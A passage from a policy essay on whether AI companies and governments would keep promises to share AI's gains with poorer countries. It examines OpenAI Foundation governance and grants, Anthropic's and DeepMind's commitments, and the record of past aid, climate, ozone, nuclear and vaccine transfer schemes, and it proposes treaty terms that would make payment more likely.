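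The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in return for 20 concessions. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. It must approve any change to the mission, and must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before doing so. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model. On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

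That last rule does not clearly cover how much money to share, so a director deciding between a dividend for investors and cheaper access for Ghana could presumably weigh the shareholders' interests. Under another concession, the Foundation must hold its charitable assets in California "for the benefit of Californians". People abroad may still benefit from its grants, but the agreement gives them no similar assurance.

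Not For Private Gain (2026) later checked the 20 concessions. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, for which there is little public evidence. It considered three potentially broken and rated the other four partial, uncertain or not yet due. The campaigners oppose the restructuring, so their judgements are not neutral, but they also credited OpenAI with real compliance. For example, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models.

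They worried mainly about the board's independence. Everyone on the OpenAI Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI had promised to add a second independent director by late October 2026. On 9 September 2026, the Foundation announced that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was joining its board. Separate directors would matter for sharing as well as safety, because someone who serves on both boards must decide whether to enforce the Foundation's claims against a company they help run.

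### What the OpenAI Foundation has paid, and to whom

The nonprofit appears to have received nothing from the cap itself. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. Much of that fall probably occurred because staff and research moved to the new company. In 2024 the nonprofit gave away $7.6 million, and it began 2025 with about $14 million.

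By the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held shares and rights to shares worth $167 billion, more than any other American charity. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes these figures from a New York Times article on the Foundation's tax filing. The filing shows about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations during 2025, or 0.02% of the Foundation's assets, although it received most of those assets only in October.

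Almost none of the 2025 money left the United States. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that $40.5 million went to 208 nonprofits through a programme for community organisations. The finance account 理财随手记 describes all 208 as American in *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (2026). That leaves roughly half a million dollars that could have gone abroad directly.

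Giving has grown since the Foundation made its $1 billion pledge in March 2026. According to the article by 理财随手记, which is labelled as AI-generated, the Foundation had approved $1 billion and paid out several hundred million by later that year. The article cites no document for these figures, so the total remains uncertain.

The largest identifiable commitment to people in poorer countries is the OpenAI Foundation's $60 million for AI weather and crop-disease forecasts. The Foundation aims to reach 100 million farmers in South and Southeast Asia and East Africa over three years, which works out to 60 cents per farmer (*AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*, 2026). The forecasts could be worth much more than they cost. The Foundation cites randomised trials in which farmers who received timely forecasts changed what and when they planted, which can raise their incomes.

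Much of this money goes first to American institutions. Three of the six grants run through the University of Chicago, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Notre Dame. Toler reports the size of Notre Dame's grant in *AIM for Scale receives $10 million*. A designer should judge such a grant mainly by what farmers gain. But who receives the money first also affects power, because a foreign ministry with no contract can't demand the next payment.

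In 2026, the Foundation's second community fund gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in 35 American states and Washington, D.C. (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). A separate $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation that year invited cities anywhere in the world to propose AI projects for public services.

Not For Private Gain considers the pace too slow. A billion dollars is less than 1% of the OpenAI Foundation's roughly $200 billion stake. American law generally requires private foundations to distribute 5% a year, which would be about $10 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, though the rule doesn't bind it. The Foundation's $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience has no deadline and would take 25 years at $1 billion a year. Its defenders can answer that it hired its first full-time staff only in March 2026 and that shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell.

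The critics also question whether all the Foundation's spending is additional. The Foundation became a founding partner of a programme to help American workers adapt to AI, whereas companies such as Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to pay from their ordinary budgets. If the nonprofit pays for something its own company would have funded anyway, the public gains nothing extra.

Even if the Foundation gave away its entire stake, the money would not compensate people for a large risk. Divided among the 6.5 billion people in non-developer countries, the $167 billion would come to about $26 each. With v = 6 and 40 years of remaining life, the earlier formula gives an acceptable risk of about one in 100,000 for that amount.

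### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, usually those with at least 2% of the shares, can sue over a failure to balance profit against the public purpose. At listed companies, a smaller holding can qualify if it is worth enough. People in Kenya or Peru could not sue merely because they were supposed to benefit.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described in 2023, gives more control to outsiders. The trustees have no financial stake in the company but hold special shares that let them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. They could choose directors who favour sharing, but their shares don't entitle the trust to distribute a fixed part of Anthropic's profits. A large enough majority of ordinary shareholders can also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

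In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He also wrote that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match those gifts. These promises are large, but the founders didn't specify how much would go abroad. If the founders together owned 10% of Anthropic, for example, their pledge would cover 8% of the company's value, and the other shareholders would have the same reason to take risks as before.

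Google DeepMind's mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, but its profits belong to Alphabet, and the mission gives nobody else a claim to them. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, and that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind has still shared valuable work, including its predictions of protein structures, which researchers abroad can use for free. But sharing those predictions does not oblige it to share later discoveries.

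Boston 25 News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* reports that Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation joined a newer effort, a coalition of 60 partners working on languages that AI handles badly. The coalition aims to reach more than 3 billion people within five years, and a secretariat will track what each member promised. Public tracking would make broken promises easier to notice, though the partners had not settled how the coalition would be governed. The coalition promises better access, which could help recipients greatly without reducing what the companies keep.

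### How competition changed Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 safety pledge is some evidence about whether companies keep voluntary commitments. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

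Anthropic had a serious argument that if one careful developer stops while its rivals continue, someone less careful may build the same dangerous system slightly later. Critics can reply that a safety pledge matters mainly when it is hard to keep, and that Anthropic could have foreseen the competition when it made the pledge. Both points can be true, but the change shows that a company with an unusually strong public commitment to safety would not bind itself to stop if its rivals continued.

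Only part of this lesson applies to sharing. A company that pauses can lose its lead within months, while one that promises a share of future profits pays nothing until the profits exist, by which point the race may be over. A company should therefore find it easier to keep a sharing promise during the race than a promise to pause.

But a promise to share can affect the race earlier, because investors pay less for a company that will give away its profits. OpenAI's removal of its profit cap is closer evidence of this, because the company changed the terms to make raising capital easier even though it did not yet owe any excess profits. In both cases the company changed its commitment openly, and the intended beneficiaries had no veto. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest that designers should worry about companies changing their promises at least as much as breaking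 them outright.

One answer is to make the promise binding only once every competitor has signed, as in the race model of Bova and colleagues. But any one company could then stop the scheme by refusing to sign.

### Making a company's promise harder to escape

Payment in advance is the simplest protection, but it can supply only part of a large transfer, so it works better alongside a promise of later payment. Suppose a country with logarithmic utility is guaranteed a 15% rise in consumption if AI goes well, and thinks a promise of more has an even chance of being kept. The total promised rise it needs to accept a 5% risk of catastrophe is then 64%, compared with 88% without the guarantee. With γ = 2 and only a 25% chance that the company keeps its promise, no promise is large enough on its own, but a total promised rise of 133% is enough if 30% is guaranteed.

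Shares held in trust can provide part of such a guarantee. OpenAI's history supports this approach. Its nonprofit had about $14 million after six years of holding a claim on excess profits, then $167 billion on paper after one transfer of shares. A trust for other countries would need some terms that the Foundation lacks. The trust's rules should fix the beneficiaries, bar trustees from having a role at the company, and require it to pay out a minimum percentage each year. The trust could hold the shares in more than one country, although the company's home government could still freeze them.

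The Foundation's shares also need protection from new domestic claims. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies give the Trump administration a 5% stake. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not said whether this would include the Foundation's current shares. If the full 5% came from the Foundation, its stake would fall from 26% to 21%, and money intended for humanity would go to the US government.

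A right to sue would let recipient governments or independent groups challenge amendments and demand overdue payments. The contract could send disputes to arbitration in a neutral country, since more than 170 countries have agreed under a 1958 convention to recognise foreign arbitration awards. But courts can refuse to enforce an award that violates public policy, and the company's main assets may be in the country least willing to seize them. The right is therefore most useful for collecting moderate debts and challenging quiet attempts to weaken the terms.

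A statute can bind every developer under a country's jurisdiction, including those that would never volunteer. It would remove the disadvantage of signing alone and make it harder to escape the obligation by selling the technology to an unbound domestic buyer. But the law should set the payment itself instead of only punishing companies that break their own policies, because a company that fears a fine for breaking its promises can promise less. An example comes from Not For Private Gain's comparison of two OpenAI safety frameworks. The voluntary one includes outside evaluation of OpenAI's models. In the other, written to comply with California and European rules, where violations can bring penalties, OpenAI commits only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders.

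These protections guard against different failures, so a designer might combine them by putting a modest block of shares in an independent trust immediately, letting beneficiaries sue to defend it, and seeking a law requiring the much larger payments due after a windfall. That would make it harder for the company to refuse to pay, but the largest payments would then depend on a legislature that could repeal the law so that its own voters keep the money.

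## Checking whether governments keep promises to share

Governments have been promising money, medicines and technology to other countries for more than 50 years. No earlier promise was large enough to show how a government would treat a debt of trillions of dollars, but the record shows which kinds of promises governments tend to keep and what the payers wanted in return.

### The 0.7% aid target

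In 1970 the UN General Assembly asked rich countries to make their "best efforts" to give 0.7% of national income in aid by the middle of the decade. In 1975 they were giving about half that, and they now give less. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), the official count for 34 donors, puts their aid at $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of their national income. Meeting the target would have taken about $470 billion. The total includes $23 billion that donors spent on refugees inside their own borders.

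Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden gave more aid than the target of 0.7% of national income, so a country can keep such a promise when its voters support it. Writing the target into law doesn't guarantee that a government will meet it. Britain made the target law in 2015, then cut its aid to 0.5% in 2021 without repealing the law, which requires only that a minister explain to Parliament why the government missed the target.

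Donors have been more generous where they see their own security at stake. In 2025 Ukraine received $44.9 billion from these donors and the EU's institutions, while all the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. But almost half of Ukraine's money came through a loan scheme, and the United States cut its aid to Ukraine by 91%.

### The $100 billion climate pledge

In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. They mobilised $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021, and first passed the target in 2022, according to the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2022* (2024). The total rose to $136.7 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

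The pledge was collective and gave no country a share to pay, so in 2020 nobody could say which government had broken it. It also didn't specify what kinds of finance would count. Loans made up 69% of the public money in 2022 and grants only 28%. The 2024 total includes $30.5 billion of private investment, and only $9.6 billion of it went to low-income countries. Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* argues that this kind of finance leaves poor countries with more debt. A cheap loan for a solar farm can still help, because the farm earns the money to repay it. But a country that has to repay a loan has received much less than its face value, so a contract to share AI's gains should count only the part of the money that is a gift.

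In 2024 governments adopted the successor goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. The OECD notes that developed countries are to take "the lead", which again assigns no shares, and that the first official progress report is due in 2028. In 2025 governments made a vaguer promise, to triple the finance for adapting to climate change by 2035. A year later they could not agree on the baseline, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), so the target still has no agreed amount.

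The Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, which helps developing countries after climate disasters, comes close to compensating countries for a danger that others created. By early 2026, governments had pledged $817 million and paid in $446 million, according to Climate Funds Update (2026). By November the fund had 176 requests worth $2.8 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. Rich countries agreed to the fund only on the understanding that it involved no liability or compensation. They would probably resist those words in an AI treaty too.

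### Paying countries to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India stayed out at first. Both expected to make millions of refrigerators, and using the old chemicals in them could have undone much of the rich countries' effort. The two countries joined after the members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals.

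The treaty states that developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on the money and technology they receive. A country that can't comply because the help is inadequate can notify the other members, who must decide what to do and can't start proceedings against it in the meantime. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the fund's committee, and any decision put to a vote needs a majority in both groups.

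Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The fund is now helping them cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of those substances but warm the climate. Almost all members have met their first HFC targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

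Donors provided a record $965 million for 2024–2026. For 2027–2029 they agreed on only $695 million (VietnamPlus, *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2*, 2026). The treaty's expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion (allAfrica, *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*, 2026). Donors never promised to meet that estimate, so they have not broken a promise. But even the most successful scheme of this kind depends on a new negotiation every three years, and the latest agreed funding covers at most 57% of the estimated need.

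### Seabed mining and nuclear technology

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made minerals on the international seabed "the common heritage of mankind". Like a Windfall Clause, it divided profits that nobody had yet earned. Mining companies could choose a payment scheme under which the international authority's share of net proceeds rose with the companies' returns, up to 70%. The 70% rate is within the range that would align the risks countries prefer. The convention could also require companies to sell their technology to the authority's own mining enterprise on fair commercial terms.

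The United States refused to sign the convention, and most other industrial countries stayed out too. To bring them in, a 1994 agreement cancelled the payment formula and the compulsory technology sales, and required only that future payment rates resemble those for mining on land. Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States still has not. By the end of 2025 nobody had begun commercial mining on the international seabed, so there were no royalties to share. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining there, outside the convention, and to study whether a separate international benefit-sharing mechanism was feasible.

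The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with peaceful nuclear technology but named no amount. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a technical cooperation fund of roughly €90 million a year, which depends on voluntary contributions and pays for projects such as cancer treatment and crop research. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites the IAEA's help as an example of how security agreements attract members.

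Larger nuclear deals have depended more on politics than on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that suppliers tend to help their allies and the enemies of their enemies. In 2008 the main suppliers opened nuclear trade to India, which had never signed the treaty. The treaty's other members had already lost some leverage in 1995, when they agreed to extend the original 25-year treaty indefinitely and could no longer make each renewal depend on better help.

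The 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran relief from sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme. The United States left in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, though Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors were still finding that Iran complied. The deal was a political commitment that the Senate had never ratified, so a new president could abandon it on his own.

### Vaccines and virus samples

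COVAX, a scheme to supply Covid-19 vaccines to every country, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered its billionth dose in January 2022 and had shipped nearly two billion when it closed at the end of 2023. Rich governments had signed their own contracts with manufacturers before COVAX had enough money to compete. COVAX also relied heavily on an Indian manufacturer, and India restricted exports when its own epidemic worsened in 2021. Doses delivered in 2023 could not make up for the shortage in 2021. A promise to share AI access or computing power could fail in the same way if the developer nation needed those resources at home during a crisis.

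The World Health Organization's influenza framework grew out of a dispute in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Under the framework, which governments adopted in 2011, companies that use the WHO's flu network together pay about $28 million a year, half of the network's running costs. Vaccine manufacturers also sign contracts promising the WHO part of their output in a pandemic, about a tenth overall. The yearly payments have given the scheme a regular income, but the vaccine contracts are untested because the last flu pandemic was in 2009, before the framework existed.

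The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 would extend this bargain to other diseases. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would reserve 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests for the WHO and donate at least half of that. But governments left the rules for sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex, and they can't sign the agreement until the annex is finished. They missed their first deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves another year (Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026). In November, after a ninth round of talks, they reported progress and scheduled three more rounds for early 2027 (Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026).

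The dispute is mainly about enforcement. More than 80 countries submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025 and want such contracts in the annex itself. The alternative is to set minimum terms and let the WHO negotiate with each manufacturer later. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries also want to let users download genetic sequences anonymously. A company could then develop a vaccine from a Congolese sample without anyone knowing that it owed Congo a share, and Congo would have nothing left to withhold once a laboratory had published the sequence.

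### Do transfers arrive when payers need the recipients?

The table compares the schemes. A concession is whatever the recipients give in return, such as cutting emissions or sending samples.

| Promise | Did payers need the recipients' cooperation? | Was payment automatic? | Did it come before or after the concession? | What arrived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7% aid target | No | No | No concession | 0.26% in 2025 |
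| $100 billion a year for climate | Yes, to cut emissions | No | Alongside | $83.3 billion in 2020; target met in 2022 |
| Loss and damage fund | No | No | No concession | $446 million of $817 million pledged |
| Multilateral Fund | Yes, to stop using the chemicals | Partly; members negotiate the total every three years | Mostly before each cut | $965 million agreed for 2024–2026 |
| Seabed royalties | Partly, for secure mining rights | Yes, by formula, until 1994 | After | Nothing by the end of 2025 |
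| Peaceful nuclear help | Yes, to prevent the spread of weapons | No | After | About €90 million a year through the IAEA, plus deals with favoured countries |
| COVAX | No | No | No concession | About half the doses by the deadline |
| Influenza framework | Yes, for virus samples | Yes, for the yearly payment | Money alongside; vaccines after | About $28 million a year; vaccines untested |
| Pandemic Agreement annex | Yes, for pathogens | Undecided | Undecided | Nothing yet |

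These cases partly support the idea that transfers arrive when payers need the recipients' cooperation. All three promises that required nothing in return fell short or were met late. The two most dependable schemes, for the ozone layer and influenza, both pay for cooperation that the payers need. But rich countries also need poorer ones to cut their emissions, and they still met their climate finance target two years late.

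The results depend more on whether recipients can keep withholding their cooperation. A developing country cuts its use of a chemical in stages, so donors who stop paying put the next stage at risk. Flu viruses change constantly, so the WHO's laboratories need new samples every year. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, countries gave up nuclear weapons in one step. They can legally withdraw with three months' notice, but withdrawing over a shortage of technical aid would alarm their neighbours and could bring sanctions.

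A rival explanation is that governments may keep these promises because they cost little. The ozone fund's largest budget was about $320 million a year, and the companies in the influenza scheme pay less than a tenth of that. Nine cases are too few to separate the two explanations, and they leave out any bargain that collapsed before anyone signed it.

Three of the promises had both a number and a deadline: 0.7% by the mid-1970s, $100 billion by 2020 and two billion doses by the end of 2021. Governments missed all three deadlines. By then they had delivered roughly half of the first promise, 83% of the second and half of the third. Recipients are better off if half of what they were promised is certain to arrive than if they have an even chance of getting all or nothing. In the earlier example of a 5% risk with logarithmic utility, a country would need to be promised a 74% rise in consumption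 to accept the risk if half was certain to arrive, compared with 88% if it had an even chance of getting everything.

### Why compensation for AI risk is a harder promise

The ozone fund pays countries to reduce a danger that also affects its donors. If the United States stopped paying, it would lose some of the ozone layer over its own territory. By contrast, a scheme to share AI's gains would compensate other countries for bearing a danger that the developer nation creates, so the United States could stop paying Malawi without disrupting its own AI programme.

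Part of an AI scheme could resemble the ozone fund. Developer nations could pay other countries to inspect data centres, keep registers of advanced chips or stop smugglers. They would have reason to keep paying, because the work would protect them too. But the payments would cover only the cost of the work and go mostly to countries with chips or data centres.

Carbon markets provide a precedent for the earlier worry that countries might start dangerous programmes so they can be paid to stop. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found in 2015 that Russian chemical plants had produced more of certain waste gases once they could earn carbon credits for destroying them. Compensation based on population avoids that problem.

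The Marshall Islands are a closer parallel to AI, because the United States controlled the technology while the islanders bore much of the harm. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958. A 1986 agreement provided $150 million and barred further claims in American courts. A tribunal set up under the agreement later awarded more than $2 billion, but the fund ran out and most of the awards went unpaid. The United States paid the fixed sum it had promised, but it did not let an independent estimate of the harm determine how much it paid.

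All of these sums are far smaller than an AI scheme would need. Compensating all non-developer countries for a 1% risk would cost roughly $4 trillion a year by the earlier estimate. The aid from all 34 donors is about 4% of that, and the ozone fund's record budget is less than one ten-thousandth. Even the 70% rate for seabed mining applied only to the net proceeds of one small industry, and those who would have paid the most rejected it before any money was due.

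### What an American or Chinese promise would be worth today

American aid fell by 56.9% in 2025, the largest annual cut by any donor on record, and core American funding for the UN fell by 87.2%. The United States left the WHO in January 2026. It has taken a similar position on AI, declining to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. That September, a White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. It does want other countries to use American AI. Dennis and colleagues note that Trump administration officials saw this as a way to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets. This gives the United States a reason to sell AI cheaply, but not to share the profits.

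The United States pays for cooperation it wants. In December 2025 Kenya signed a health agreement that could provide it with up to $1.6 billion over five years, and American officials have sought access to pathogen samples alongside such deals. In 2024 Congress approved $7.1 billion over 20 years for the Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau. The money doesn't depend on yearly votes, and in return the United States can keep other countries' armed forces out of a large part of the Pacific.

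China's public position is more favorable to sharing. It signed the Paris declaration, founded the World AI Cooperation Organization and supports help for developing countries through the UN. In May 2025 it promised the WHO $500 million over five years, which averages about 0.0005% of China's output a year. Neither government has publicly offered other countries a fixed share of its gains from AI.

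China would also have to accept a duty to pay, which it has avoided elsewhere. Under the Montreal Protocol it counts as a developing country and has received money from the fund. In climate talks it describes its help to poorer countries as voluntary. If an AI treaty copied the old lists of rich and poor countries, China would have no duty to pay despite being one of the two developer nations, and Congress would be unlikely to accept that.

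The record supports only a rough judgement about credibility. A designer might assume an 80% chance that either government would keep paying tens of millions of dollars a year for cooperation it needed. A 10% or 20% chance seems generous for a promise of several percent of national income with nothing in return. With a 20% chance of payment and v = 6, a country would need the promise of a 35% to 43% rise in consumption to accept even a 1% risk, compared with about 6% if payment were certain.

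### Treaty terms that would make payment more likely

A treaty should specify who owes what. It could set a percentage for each developer nation, define the baseline, count only the grant portion of any loan, and require annual public reports. The climate pledge lacked all of these terms at first. They would let other governments see who hasn't paid, though they wouldn't force anyone to pay.

Payment should also be automatic. A treaty can't spend American money without an act of Congress. Congress could pass a standing appropriation, as it did for the Pacific islands, or a levy that AI companies paid directly into the fund. A levy of 2% of the credits from a carbon market raised about $200 million for the UN's Adaptation Fund without the need for yearly donations. Then the price of credits collapsed. The fund now relies on pledges, which came to about $50 million at the 2026 climate summit,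 against a target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026–2029 (Down To Earth, *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues*, 2026). A levy on AI profits would also raise less if profits fell, but this would matter less if its purpose was to share a windfall, because there would be a smaller windfall to share.

Recipients should give their cooperation in stages. Countries that agreed to open their markets, enforce export controls or forgo frontier systems could renew those commitments every two or three years, but only if the last payment had arrived in full. The treaty could also suspend their duties automatically after a missed payment, which would go further than the Montreal Protocol. These measures would help countries that have something to withhold. To protect the others, the treaty should treat a missed payment to any member as a missed payment to all. The Netherlands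 would then be allowed to relax its export controls if Malawi's money did not arrive, though it might choose not to.

A developer nation should not be able to escape its promise to share by leaving the treaty. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for 10 or 20 years after a country withdraws, and investors continued to bring cases against Italy after it left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2016. An AI treaty could likewise require a developer nation to keep sharing the profits of any system its companies trained while it was a member. Recipients would have to watch for companies that delay training a new system until their government has left.

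No court could make either developer nation pay. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States owed Nicaragua reparations, but the United States refused to pay and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China rejected a 2016 tribunal ruling on the South China Sea. Congress can also override a treaty within American law by passing a later statute.

Money is safer once it is outside the payer's control. The two developer nations could place a deposit with trustees in several other countries and forfeit it if they missed a payment. A deposit of 0.1% of their combined output would be about $50 billion, more than 50 times the ozone fund's largest three-year budget. It could cover many years of payments for inspections and chip registers. But as compensation for 6.5 billion people, it would provide less than $8 each, which by the earlier formula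 would justify a risk of about one in 330,000.
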